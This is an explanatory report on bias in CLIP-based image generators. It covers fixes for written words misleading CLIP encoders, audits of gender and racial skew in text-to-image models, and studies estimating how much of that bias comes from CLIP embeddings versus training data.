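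Switching off these heads raised accuracy by 17 to 22 percentage points, depending on the encoder, on pictures from 100 ImageNet categories with words pasted on them. On the ordinary versions of these pictures, accuracy changed by less than one point. The researchers also varied the heads' attention to the picture gradually. As this attention decreased, the written word had less influence, which is good evidence that these heads cause the problem.

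However, this correction made the encoders 8 to 30 percentage points worse at recognising written words. The original encoder is the better choice when the text in a reference image matters most, such as the words on a shop sign. A visual prompt is more flexible because the user can replace the object prompt with the text prompt.

Liu and colleagues record how strongly each reading head normally responds to pictures without text, and suppress a head only if its response to a new picture is unusually strong. This keeps most of the protection with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. Their method for finding the heads also works without labelled images.

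A finer-grained method divides the encoder's activity into many small features. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the 768 numbers for each token as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 49,152. They found features that were more active when a picture contained pasted words, added others that pointed in similar directions, and set all 495 of them, about 1% of the dictionary, to zero. This lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

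Both teams tested their method on the 180 photographs that Materzyńska and colleagues had collected of objects with misleading sticky notes. Both teams also tested the learned word that Azuma and Matsui place before each category name.

| Correction | Tested by | Encoder | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads off | Hufe and colleagues | ViT-B | 53.9% | 85.0% |
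| Attention heads off | Hufe and colleagues | ViT-L | 50.6% | 60.6% |
| Learned word in the label | Hufe and colleagues | ViT-L | 50.6% | 82.8% |
| Features off | Joseph and colleagues | ViT-B | 54% | 79% |
| Learned word in the label | Joseph and colleagues | ViT-B | 54% | 83% |
| Features off and learned word | Joseph and colleagues | ViT-B | 54% | 88% |

With only 180 photographs, differences of a few points may be due to chance, and the two teams used different ViT-B models. Still, the learned word did about as well as, or better than, the changes to the encoder. Yet it doesn't change the image embedding, so any picture decoded from that embedding would stay the same. Better classification therefore doesn't show that a correction would improve generated images.

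### Has anyone turned a corrected embedding into a picture?

No one appears to have published a test of a decoder like DALL-E 2's on image embeddings corrected for task bias. Menon and colleagues name image generation as a reason to correct the bias, but test their prompts only on recognition.

The closest experiment uses CLIP as a guide instead. Materzyńska and colleagues worked with VQGAN+CLIP, a program that follows the similarity score as StyleCLIP does but starts with a random image. The program often writes the prompt into the picture, which increases the similarity. Its pictures for "peas" and "police" showed both the thing and the letters of the word. The researchers then applied their matrices to the embeddings before computing the similarity, and generated pictures for 1,000 real words and 1,000 nonsense words. With the "forget to spell" matrix, the pictures still showed what the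 word meant, but the letters largely disappeared.

Azuma and Matsui achieved something similar by changing only the text. When they added their learned word to the prompt, VQGAN+CLIP still drew what the prompt described, but any writing in the image was meaningless strings of letters instead of the prompt. This can work because the program compares an image embedding with a text embedding, so changing either one affects the result. But they show only a few samples. In both experiments, the program builds a picture from scratch to match a prompt, so neither shows whether a correction can recover an object from a reference image.

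Decoders can use edited image embeddings. Ramesh and colleagues calculated the difference between the CLIP embeddings of two captions, such as "a photo of an adult lion" and "a photo of lion cub". When they rotated the embedding of a lion photograph towards this difference and decoded it, the lion became a cub. Joseph and colleagues also mention 2024 work in which Gytis Daujotas used sparse autoencoder features to change a diffusion model's output. The same techniques might reduce the influence of writing in a reference image, but these examples deliberately changed a picture's content and did not correct a bias.

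Applying the corrections to a real generator would raise further problems. A decoder works only with embeddings from the encoder it was trained with. The embeddings that Menon and colleagues studied have 512 numbers and those of DALL-E 2 have 1,024, so the visual prompts would have to be retrained. A prompted image may also produce an embedding unlike any in the decoder's training data, which could make the output worse. Hufe and colleagues point out that their method keeps written words out of the class token, but adapters such as IP-Adapter can also use the tokens for individual parts of the picture, where the writing remains.

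Hufe and colleagues also tried a simpler solution for writing in pictures, which was to find the text with a text detector and blur it before CLIP received the picture. In all five encoders, this worked better than switching off attention heads. In one of them, accuracy on pictures with pasted words was 79.6% with blurring and 68.8% with the heads off. Blurring changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than 0.3 percentage points. It requires extra computation for every picture, but it should also work with IP-Adapter, because the text is gone before the encoder produces any tokens. Blurring can't help when the embedding favours an action over an object. Of the corrections described here, only the visual prompts address that case, and the evidence for them is limited to choosing between two labels.

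## What do audits find when image generators depict people?

Researchers have studied demographic bias in image generators far more often than task bias. Most of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers enter prompts that don't specify gender or race and count who appears in the pictures. Audits from 2025 and 2026 still found clear skews, including in generators that don't contain CLIP.

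### How an audit works

An audit starts with a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a nurse". The generator makes several pictures from it, each starting with different random noise. People, an image classifier or a vision-language model then label the perceived gender or race of the person in each picture, and the researchers compare the mix of labels with a target.

The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two common targets for a generator's output: an even split between groups, and official statistics such as a census. If 85% of a country's engineers are men and a generator draws engineers as men 90% of the time, its output is 40 percentage points from an even split but only 5 from the official figure.

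With more than two groups, researchers need a single number for the distance between the pictures and the target. One option is the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x}|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

P(x) is the share of pictures that show group x, and Q(x) is that group's share in the target. In an invented example, a town is 60% White, 20% Black and 20% Asian, and the pictures are 90% White, 5% Black and 5% Asian. The differences are 30, 15 and 15 points, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.30. To match the town, 30% of the pictures would have to show someone from a different group.

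Researchers usually calculate the distance for each prompt and then average the results. If they pooled all the images first, a generator that drew only female nurses and only male engineers would look balanced.

Auditors also have to choose between testing more prompts and generating more pictures per prompt. For a true share of 50%, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points with 10 pictures per prompt and about 10 points with 100. Chance also inflates the average distance from an even split, because random misses in either direction count as positive distances. A generator that chose men or women by coin toss would miss an even split by an average of 19 points with 4 pictures per prompt, 12 points with 10 and 4 points with 100.

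### The first audits

Three studies from 2023 shaped how these audits are done. *Stable Bias* by Luccioni and colleagues used 146 prompts with 30 pictures each, while Bianchi and colleagues used 10 prompts with 100 pictures each, according to *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* by Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026). *DALL-Eval* by Cho, Zala and Bansal measured how far the output of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion was from an even split.

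In a summary for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Bianchi and colleagues report that ordinary prompts produced substantial stereotypes in Stable Diffusion and DALL-E. For example, Smith and colleagues note in their survey that "a person stealing" yielded faces with dark skin. They also cite a 2023 study in which Naik and Nushi compared generated images with US workforce statistics and found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of the real figures.

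### Occupations

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) audited five newer generators with 151 occupations. It used 1,057 prompts in English and German, and each generator made four pictures per prompt, 21,140 in total. A classifier labelled the gender and ethnicity of the faces.

Across the five generators, the share of women in images from the English prompts followed familiar stereotypes: 14% in construction and maintenance, 26% in technical jobs, 37% in business and management, 56% in office work and 72% in health and social care. However, four of the five generators drew a smaller majority of men in technical jobs than German employment statistics show, so they overrepresented men compared with an even split but not compared with the actual workforce.

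The ethnic skew was stronger and differed widely between generators. The table also gives the results of a vote in which website visitors compared pictures from two generators and chose the less biased set. The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, which rise with each win.

| Generator | White faces, English prompts | White faces, German prompts | Visitors' rating for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
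| DALL-E 3 | 43.0% | 46.3% | 1082 |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 69.7% | 81.5% | 1011 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 67.7% | 96.7% | 994 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 86.8% | 93.8% | 959 |
| Playground v2.5 | 91.5% | 88.2% | 953 |

The ratings broadly follow the share of white faces, so visitors may have judged the pictures partly by ethnic variety. But the ratings rest on only 459 comparisons, and four pictures are too few to estimate a distribution well. In the English comparisons alone, Midjourney scored slightly higher than DALL-E 3.

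Klassert and colleagues measured gender imbalance with a score that runs from 0 for an even split to 0.5 when everyone has the same gender. DALL-E 3 scored 0.195 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.381. *DALL-Eval* reported similar scores of 0.198 for DALL-E 2 and 0.362 for an earlier Stable Diffusion, so there is no sign of progress in either family, although the two audits used different prompts. DALL-E 3 may be more balanced than its score suggests, because if the researchers calculated the score separately for each prompt's four pictures, a generator equally likely to depict a man or a woman in each picture would average about 0.19.

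German job titles such as "Buchhalter" (accountant) are grammatically masculine. Given such titles, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 drew men more than 80% of the time. The masculine form could itself specify a man, so these prompts may not be quite neutral.

In a smaller audit, one generator's bias varied widely between occupations and between gender and race. For *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) made ten pictures for each of five occupations with five generators and labelled them by hand. FLUX.1-dev drew 56% of CEOs as women, but all of its CEOs were white. It drew only women as nurses and only men as software engineers. *BAFIS* found that FLUX.1-dev favoured female faces overall, but an overall average can obscure such differences between occupations.

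### Places and surnames

Place names and surnames are also proxies for race, meaning that they indicate it without stating it. US courts accept proxies as evidence of discrimination in housing, employment and voting cases. Mucher and colleagues used them to audit Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and FLUX.1-schnell. They wrote 50 prompts each for occupations, places and surnames, such as "a person from Baltimore", and generated 100 pictures per prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the apparent race of the people pictured, and the researchers compared each race's share with US census data for the same occupation, place or surname.

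| Generator | Average distance, occupations | Places | Surnames |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.330 | 0.299 | 0.302 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.313 | 0.325 | 0.299 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.523 |

All three generators drew too few Black people. Imagen was the most extreme, with only 172 of its roughly 15,000 pictures labelled as Black. Whenever the census share of Black people for a prompt was above 5%, Imagen fell short of it. The largest gaps were for places and surnames where more than 40% of people are Black, which an audit of occupations alone would have missed.

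The generators were most accurate for surnames with a clear national origin. The distance was below 0.1 in all three generators for "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim". Results were much worse for surnames common among Black Americans, such as "Charles". One possible reason is that "Charles" is a much weaker clue to a person's background than "Chen", and the generators may fall back on a default when the clue is weak.

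White people were too common in pictures from Imagen and FLUX.1-schnell, but too rare in those from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which drew too many Asian people for "a CEO" and "an actor" but too few for "a nail technician". Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures had the widest range of skin tones, even though its racial shares were furthest from the census. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, people labelled as Black averaged 31.5 in its pictures, 48.0 in FLUX.1-schnell's and 50.1 in Imagen's, a difference that counting people by race would not have revealed.

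### Ordinary words that change who appears

Audits with fixed prompts find only the skews that their authors thought to look for. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, had a language model search for natural-sounding prompts that don't mention gender or race but still produce mostly one group. The search looks for the prompt s with the highest value of

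$$J(a,s)=\log P(s)+\lambda\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(A=a\mid \text{noise}_i,s)\Big)$$

P(s) is the probability that the language model gives to the prompt, and including it keeps the wording natural. The second term is the average probability that a picture made from the prompt will show group a, such as men. Small classifiers estimate this quickly from the denoiser's internal values in K partly finished pictures (usually ten). The weight λ sets how much the skew counts compared with natural wording. The language model generates the prompt one token at a time, and the program keeps the ten best partial prompts at each step.

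The language model's ordinary prompts led Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce 69% men and 27% women. Searching for prompts that favour men raised men's share to 91%, and searching for prompts that favour women raised women's share to 66%. Each figure comes from about 100 prompts with ten pictures each, after the researchers removed any prompt that revealed the gender.

Adding a few words to a prompt greatly changed the share of men and women in the pictures. For "artist", 58% of the pictures showed men. Adding "focusing intently" raised that share to 79%, while adding "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women. Mentions of screens, computers and deep thought shifted the results toward men, and mentions of libraries, gardens and cosy rooms shifted them toward women. Some of the discovered phrases, such as one about a red dress, aren't gender-neutral in everyday use, so a skewed result is less surprising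 for them than for a phrase about concentrating on a task.

The search also found prompts that produced biased images in versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had corrected for bias. In one version, a standard set of occupation prompts produced 49% men, but the search found prompts that produced 76%. A correction that works on the prompts its developers had in mind can therefore fail on slightly longer ones.

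Ordinary words can also shift the gender balance in newer generators, but the search was less effective on them. Telling the language model to write subtly stereotyped prompts produced 81% men in a FLUX model and 79% in Stable Diffusion 3.5, while the search reached at most 68% and 71%. Plitsis and colleagues had cut the test pictures to one per step for these models to save computing time, which may have weakened the search.

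### When the prompt does name the attribute

A user who notices a skew can ask for something else, but the generator may not produce it. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, tested this with 1,831 scenes based on stereotypes that people wrote for earlier language research. Each scene has three prompts: one leaves the attribute open, one names the stereotypical attribute, and one names the opposite. The attributes include gender, race, religion, age, and personality traits associated with a profession.

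Qwen-Image, which takes its embeddings from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL rather than from CLIP, drew the stereotype in 52% of the pictures for neutral prompts and the opposite in 5%. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers started with 4,705 scenes and kept only those in which Qwen-Image's neutral pictures leaned towards the stereotype.

When prompts explicitly requested an attribute, Qwen-Image drew the stereotypical one in 72% of cases but the opposite one in only 48%. In scenes where all three neutral pictures had shown the stereotype, the figures were 97% and 54%, and 31% of the pictures requested with the opposite attribute showed the stereotype instead. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", every sampled picture showed a man.

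In scenes without a stereotyped default, both requests succeeded about equally often, at around 38%. The imbalance therefore grows with the strength of the default. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. A lack of training pictures that contradict the stereotype could cause both the default and the imbalance.

### Photos, storyboards and comics

Most audits use prompts for a single photograph of one person. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) instead used prompts that describe two people without saying which of them had a certain trait or caused a problem. In one, either a truck driver or an optometrist fails to help with an event. The researchers wrote 70 prompts in English and 70 in Korean, and requested each scene as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. They labelled about 2,400 pictures by hand as biased,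 counter-biased or neutral.

The four proprietary generators, two from OpenAI and two from Google, produced biased photos in 25.9% of cases. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Korean prompts gave more biased results than English ones, by 7.2 points on average.

Biased results seem to rise in comics mainly because the format leaves less room for neutral ones, which doesn't necessarily mean that the generators become more prejudiced. A comic has to tell a story, so it usually has to show who fails. With English prompts, GPT-Image-2's share of neutral results fell from 68% in photos to 16% in comics, while biased results rose from 18% to 40% and counter-biased ones from about 15% to 43%. Across all four proprietary generators, about 42% of English comics were biased and about 41% were counter-biased.

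The stories do contain stereotypes that this count misses. The pictures showed the truck driver failing through confusion and incompetence, whereas the optometrist failed only because of being too busy. Some comics had captions that rejected a stereotype outright while the drawings relied on it.

The study also included two open generators that contain CLIP: FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion. On average, 93.6% of their pictures were neutral. Park, Min and colleagues attribute this largely to the generators' poor ability to follow instructions. A generator that can't depict the described situation can't portray anyone in it as at fault, so these results aren't evidence that CLIP-based generators are fairer.

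### Does the skew disappear without CLIP?

Bias persists in generators that read the prompt with a language model, and it may be slightly stronger than in generators that use CLIP and T5. The most direct comparison of the two kinds is *Aligned but Stereotypical?* by Park, An and colleagues (2025). They wrote 1,024 prompts, from bare occupations to detailed scenes, and made ten pictures per prompt with each generator. Vision-language models labelled gender, age, ethnicity and body type. If a prompt named one of these attributes, the researchers left that attribute out of the score for that prompt.

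The score measures how far a split is from even, on a scale from 0 (no skew) to 1 (maximum skew). The table gives average scores based on labels from two of the labelling models.

| Generator | Reads the prompt with | Score, labels by InternVL3 | Score, labels by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP and T5 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 0.806 | 0.748 |
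| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | CLIP and T5 | 0.842 | 0.886 |
| SANA 1.5 | Gemma 2 | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.867 | 0.897 |

With InternVL3's labels, the two generators without CLIP have the highest scores, but they average only 0.04 more than the other four. With GPT-4o's labels, FLUX.1 Kontext scores worse than SANA. All six scores are high partly because each is an average that includes age, and pictures of people at work naturally show adults. The comparison doesn't cover generators that rely on CLIP alone, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

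*IMPLICIT-Bench* also compares Stable Diffusion 3, which contains CLIP, with Qwen-Image, and the result depends on which scenes are counted. On a stereotyping scale from 0 to 5, neutral pictures across all 4,705 original scenes averaged slightly higher for Stable Diffusion 3, at 1.86 compared with 1.62. In the selected scenes, Qwen-Image averaged slightly higher, at 3.39 compared with 3.15, but the selection favoured scenes in which Qwen-Image showed a stereotype.

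Dai and colleagues also scored two current commercial generators on the selected scenes. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, the highest of all, although it followed the prompt in 99.6% of its pictures. Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. Following prompts more accurately evidently doesn't remove stereotypes from details the prompt doesn't specify.

The choice of target can also reverse a ranking. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had the lowest score when models were compared with an even split, but its Turbo version was the furthest from the US census in Mucher and colleagues' audit. Drawing many Asian people moves a generator's output closer to an even split between ethnic groups but further from the makeup of the US population.

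### Do language models add a bias of their own?

Park, An and colleagues suspect that system prompts cause the difference in their comparison. These prompts are fixed instructions that developers place before the user's prompt, for example to make the language model account for colours, sizes and positions. SANA and Qwen-Image both use them.

The researchers tested what such an instruction adds by having SANA's language model, Gemma 2, write out a description instead of passing its internal values to the denoiser. For "a farmer", all ten descriptions contained male words, and all ten generated pictures showed men. Across all bare occupation prompts, the gender in the text matched the gender in the pictures in 64% of cases. The denoiser never receives these descriptions, so they are only indirect evidence of what the embedding contains.

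Removing the system prompt, the more direct test, changed little. Qwen-Image's average score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 and SANA's from 0.876 to 0.867, while SANA's score for gender alone rose slightly. Most of the skew must therefore come from other sources.

When the language model first identified which stereotypes a prompt might evoke and then wrote a new system prompt to counter them, the scores fell to 0.844 for Qwen-Image and 0.790 for SANA. A single fixed instruction to be fair slightly raised both scores on bare occupation prompts.

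Language models can also add bias by rewriting the user's prompt before any encoder receives it. When the researchers had Qwen2.5 expand neutral prompts into longer descriptions, it sometimes inserted words such as "his", "woman" or "late 40s". The expanded prompts produced more skewed pictures in all six generators, including those with CLIP. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the score rose from 0.756 with bare occupations to 0.841 with expanded prompts.

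### Why an audit can't identify the cause

An audit measures only the generated images, so it doesn't show whether the skew came from CLIP or from the denoiser, which may also exaggerate what it has learned. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which women made up 25% of the engineers in the training data but only about 10% of those in the generated pictures. They add that the compression step used by many generators could discard details such as darker skin tones, but they don't measure how often this happens.

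Commercial products can completely mask a skew by rewriting prompts without showing the user. Suppose a generator draws men 80% of the time for "an engineer", and the provider's software adds the word "woman" to three out of eight prompts. If the generator always draws a woman when that word is added, men appear in 5/8 × 80% = 50% of the pictures. An audit would then find perfect balance, although neither the encoder nor the denoiser has changed.

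In Raza and colleagues' small audit, 70% of the CEOs DALL-E 3 depicted were women, compared with only 30% of the nurses, and most people in both groups were Asian. These unusual results may come from OpenAI's software, which automatically rewrites DALL-E 3's prompts, as Klassert and colleagues point out. The rewriting could produce such a pattern by adding demographic words, but neither study measured how often it added them.

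Safety filters can distort the count in either direction. If a generator draws 80 men and 20 women and a filter blocks half of the pictures of women, 89% of the remaining pictures show men. In the *IMPLICIT-Bench* test, Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests, mostly for prompts about race, religion and professions, so its comparatively low score covers only the pictures it returned.

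Comparing generators with and without CLIP doesn't isolate CLIP's effect, because they also differ in their training data, denoisers and developers. Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, share almost no components. Even generators that share CLIP can behave very differently. FLUX.1-schnell drew too many white people and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo drew too few. According to GPT-4o's labels, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1 Kontext differ by 0.080, more than the 0.066 gap between the average generator with CLIP and the average one without it. To measure CLIP's own contribution, researchers have to change only the encoder or its embedding.

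## How much of the demographic bias comes from CLIP?

Nobody has yet quantified CLIP's share of the bias. A biased text embedding can skew a generator's images even if the training images are balanced, but the effect was modest in a small experiment that tested this. Denoisers also learn demographic bias directly from their training images, and most measurements can't separate the two sources.

### How well the training data predicts the bias

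To find out how far the training data predicts a model's bias, Girrbach and colleagues first identified who appears in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. A detection program found about 277 million people, and the researchers used a classifier to label the apparent gender and race of the 200 million who appeared large enough to judge. It labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women. It labelled 28% as white, four times as many as the next largest racial group, and could not determine the race of more than half.

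The researchers then took 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "client". For each category, they collected images that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women. They measured the data's bias as the share of these images that showed women.

They measured CLIP's bias in models trained on the same collection, using the score

$$d(c)=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(x,c)-\text{mean}_{y\in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{std}_{w\in F\cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

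where c is the text embedding of the category, F is a set of embeddings of pictures of women, and M is the same for men. Suppose "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.24 with the pictures of women and 0.22 with those of men, and the standard deviation over all the pictures is 0.02 (invented numbers). The score is then 1, a lean towards women.

A straight line fitted to the data's bias explained 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on which pictures of men and women the researchers used. The highest figure was for pictures from LAION-400M itself. The line explained 64% of the variation for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 63% for 1.4, based on 100 usable generated pictures per category where the researchers could get that many. More flexible curves added only one to three percentage points. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions mentioning the categories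 came with pictures of people who weren't white.

The data predicts much of the gender bias in both models, but that doesn't show how the bias entered Stable Diffusion. Its denoiser learned from LAION images, while its text encoder came from OpenAI, which trained CLIP on other web images that probably contain similar stereotypes. The correlation would therefore look much the same whether the bias came from the denoiser or the text encoder. The unexplained 36% isn't a measure of CLIP's share either, since it also includes chance and everything a simple count of co-occurrences misses.

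A good fit also doesn't measure the size of the skew. Suppose a generator drew 10% women wherever its data had 30%, and 90% wherever its data had 70%. A straight line would predict its output perfectly, even though the generator had doubled every deviation from 50%.

### Does Stable Diffusion exaggerate its data?

If a generator's pictures are more skewed than its training images, something other than the images must have added to the bias, and CLIP is an obvious suspect. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for such an increase in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. They compared training images for 62 occupations with 500 generated pictures per occupation for each of four prompts. Their measure of amplification is

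$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training images. For the engineers mentioned in the previous section, with 25% women in training and 10% in the output, amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

Across all occupations, the average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points. But the test prompts never mentioned gender, while almost 60% of the training captions did, more often when the person's gender was unusual for the job. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women contained a gender word, compared with 30% of those for men. Captions that say only "engineer" are therefore more likely to describe a man than captions about engineers in general. Among engineers whose captions had no gender words, only about 10% were women, the same share as in the generated pictures.

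The researchers matched captions and prompts more and more closely, and most of the amplification disappeared:

| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts, without gender words | 4.35 points |
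| The training captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 points |

For the last row, they changed the prompts instead of the captions, using the generator's own training captions as prompts. Part of this close match is expected, because many of those captions state the gender. For the captions that don't, amplification was 2.05 points.

Given a familiar caption, then, Stable Diffusion draws roughly the mix of men and women that its training images contain, so CLIP can't be making the average skew much worse on such captions. CLIP could have a larger effect on short, vague prompts. With "A portrait photo of" an occupation, a gap of 8.72 points remained even after the best matching of captions. The study also left out occupations whose skew changed direction between training and output, where the generator did not simply copy its data.

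Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate CLIP's contribution, because OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's training data. Their result also doesn't help users, who usually write short prompts and, whatever the explanation, get images for "engineer" in which 10% of the people are women.

### A proof for extreme cases

Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) prove in *Bias Begets Bias* that a strong enough bias in the embedding must also appear in the pictures. Their proof uses a neutral prompt, such as "nurse", and two versions that name a gender, "woman nurse" and "man nurse". Each prompt gives a distribution of possible pictures, and the proof compares these distributions using the total variation distance introduced earlier, which is 1 if they have no pictures in common.

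It rests on two assumptions. The first is that the denoiser makes similar predictions for similar embeddings, meaning that if two embeddings are a distance d apart, its predictions differ by at most L·d, where L is a constant. The second is that "woman nurse" and "man nurse" give almost entirely different pictures, with a distance of at least 1 − ε, where ε is small.

Now suppose that the embedding of "nurse" lies very close to that of "woman nurse":

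$$d=\|e(\text{nurse})-e(\text{woman nurse})\|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{T}\,L}$$

T is the length of the denoising process. The argument then goes as follows.

1. At every moment of denoising, the predictions for the two prompts differ by at most L·d.
2. A standard theorem about diffusion adds up the squares of these differences over the whole process. It limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ, to at most T·L²·d².
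3. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on the total variation distance, which can't exceed the square root of half the divergence. The distance between the pictures for "nurse" and "woman nurse" is therefore at most √T·L·d, and so at most ε.
4. The pictures for "man nurse" are at least 1 − ε away from those for "woman nurse". Since "nurse" is within ε of "woman nurse", it must be at least 1 − 2ε away from "man nurse".

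The last step conflicts with balance. Kuchlous and colleagues call a generator balanced if the pictures for "nurse" are within 1 − v of those for each gender, where v is the share that gender should have. The theorem requires ε to be less than half the smallest v, so 1 − 2ε is greater than 1 − v for every gender.

Suppose ε = 0.1, T = 50, L = 1 and the required share for men is 0.3. The theorem then applies if the distance between the two embeddings is at most 0.1/√50, or about 0.014. In that case, the pictures for "nurse" are at least 0.8 away from those for "man nurse", but balance requires a distance of at most 0.7. If "woman nurse" always produces women, then "nurse" produces men at most 10% of the time.

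This condition is very strict, as the researchers acknowledge. Two unit vectors 0.014 apart have a cosine similarity of 0.9999. The condition is even stricter for a denoiser that reacts more strongly to the prompt. If L were 7 instead of 1, for example because classifier-free guidance amplifies the effect of the embedding, the vectors could be at most 0.002 apart.

Kuchlous and colleagues conclude that a balanced generator needs an unbiased embedding. Their proof rules out a balanced generator only when an embedding almost coincides with that of one group, so it doesn't cover milder bias. An unbiased embedding is also not sufficient. Even if "nurse" were exactly as far from "man nurse" as from "woman nurse", a denoiser trained mostly on images of female nurses could still draw mostly women.

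### Balanced pictures, biased embeddings

The same team tested the idea by training a small generator from scratch. They wanted training pictures with no gender skew, so that any skew in the output would have to come from the embeddings. They used Stable Diffusion to make 36,000 pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with 6,000 men and 6,000 women in each category. Everyone was white with black hair, and the clothing and background were the same for both genders.

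The researchers took the embeddings from w2vNEWS, an older set of word vectors, instead of CLIP, because the gender bias in w2vNEWS was well documented and they found no equally thorough study of CLIP's text embeddings. In w2vNEWS, "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.441 with "woman" and 0.255 with "man". "Philosopher" is closer to "man" (0.290) than to "woman" (0.176), and "person" is almost neutral.

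After training, they generated pictures for each word. The pictures were only 64 by 64 pixels and often poor, so they discarded those without a recognisable person, gender or occupation, then had two people sort the rest by gender.

| Word | Similarity with "woman" / "man" | Women in the training pictures | Pictures kept | Women in the generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.441 / 0.255 | 50% | 109 | 59.6% |
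| Person | 0.547 / 0.534 | 50% | 139 | 50.4% |
| Philosopher | 0.176 / 0.290 | 50% | 130 | 44.6% |

The generated images were biased in the same direction as the embeddings. The denoiser could in principle have avoided this, because its training data paired the vector for "nurse" with equal numbers of pictures of men and women. A network that had learned this data perfectly would have drawn men half the time, however close "nurse" was to "woman". But real networks tend to treat similar vectors alike. The vector for "woman" was always paired with a picture of a woman, and some of that association seems to have spread to "nurse".

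The samples are small, however. An unbiased generator would fairly often produce a skew as large as the one for philosophers, and about one time in twenty would produce one as large as the one for nurses. The contrast between the two words is better evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap of 15 points only about 2% of the time. The team also discarded more than a third of the nurse pictures, which could have created part of the skew if male nurses came out badly more often than female ones. They didn't train a second generator with neutral vectors for comparison.

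Even taken at face value, the result shows that the embeddings changed the share of women by less than ten percentage points. In the small audit described earlier, FLUX.1-dev drew every nurse as a woman. The two systems are too different to compare directly, but this experiment gives no evidence that biased embeddings could produce such a result unless the training images also contributed.

The team has only a correlation for CLIP itself. They took pictures of 146 professions from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and checked whether each profession's text embedding was closer to its version with "man" or with "woman". Professions closer to the "man" version tended to have more men in the pictures, but the correlation was mild. Another CLIP model classified the people as men or women, so its own biases may have affected the result.

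### Following the skew from prompt to picture

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, also compared the skew at successive stages of generation. They took captions containing "person" or "people" and made a feminine version of each with "woman" or "women" and a masculine version with "man" or "men". They generated all three pictures from the same starting noise, then measured whether the neutral version was more similar to the feminine or the masculine one. For the finished pictures, they compared CLIP image embeddings, among other measures. The table gives their average cosine similarities for one set of 418 captions.

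| Generator | Prompt embedding: neutral–feminine / neutral–masculine | Denoiser's final output | Finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.909 / 0.931 | 0.770 / 0.798 | 0.794 / 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.767 / 0.790 | 0.797 / 0.817 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.755 / 0.782 | 0.805 / 0.820 |

The neutral version was closer to the masculine one at every stage, in all three generators and for all five sets of prompts. The neutral pictures also resembled the masculine ones more in the objects they contained, including objects the prompt didn't mention. The feminine pictures had more children and food and less sports equipment. Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias starts in the text embedding and persists through the later stages.

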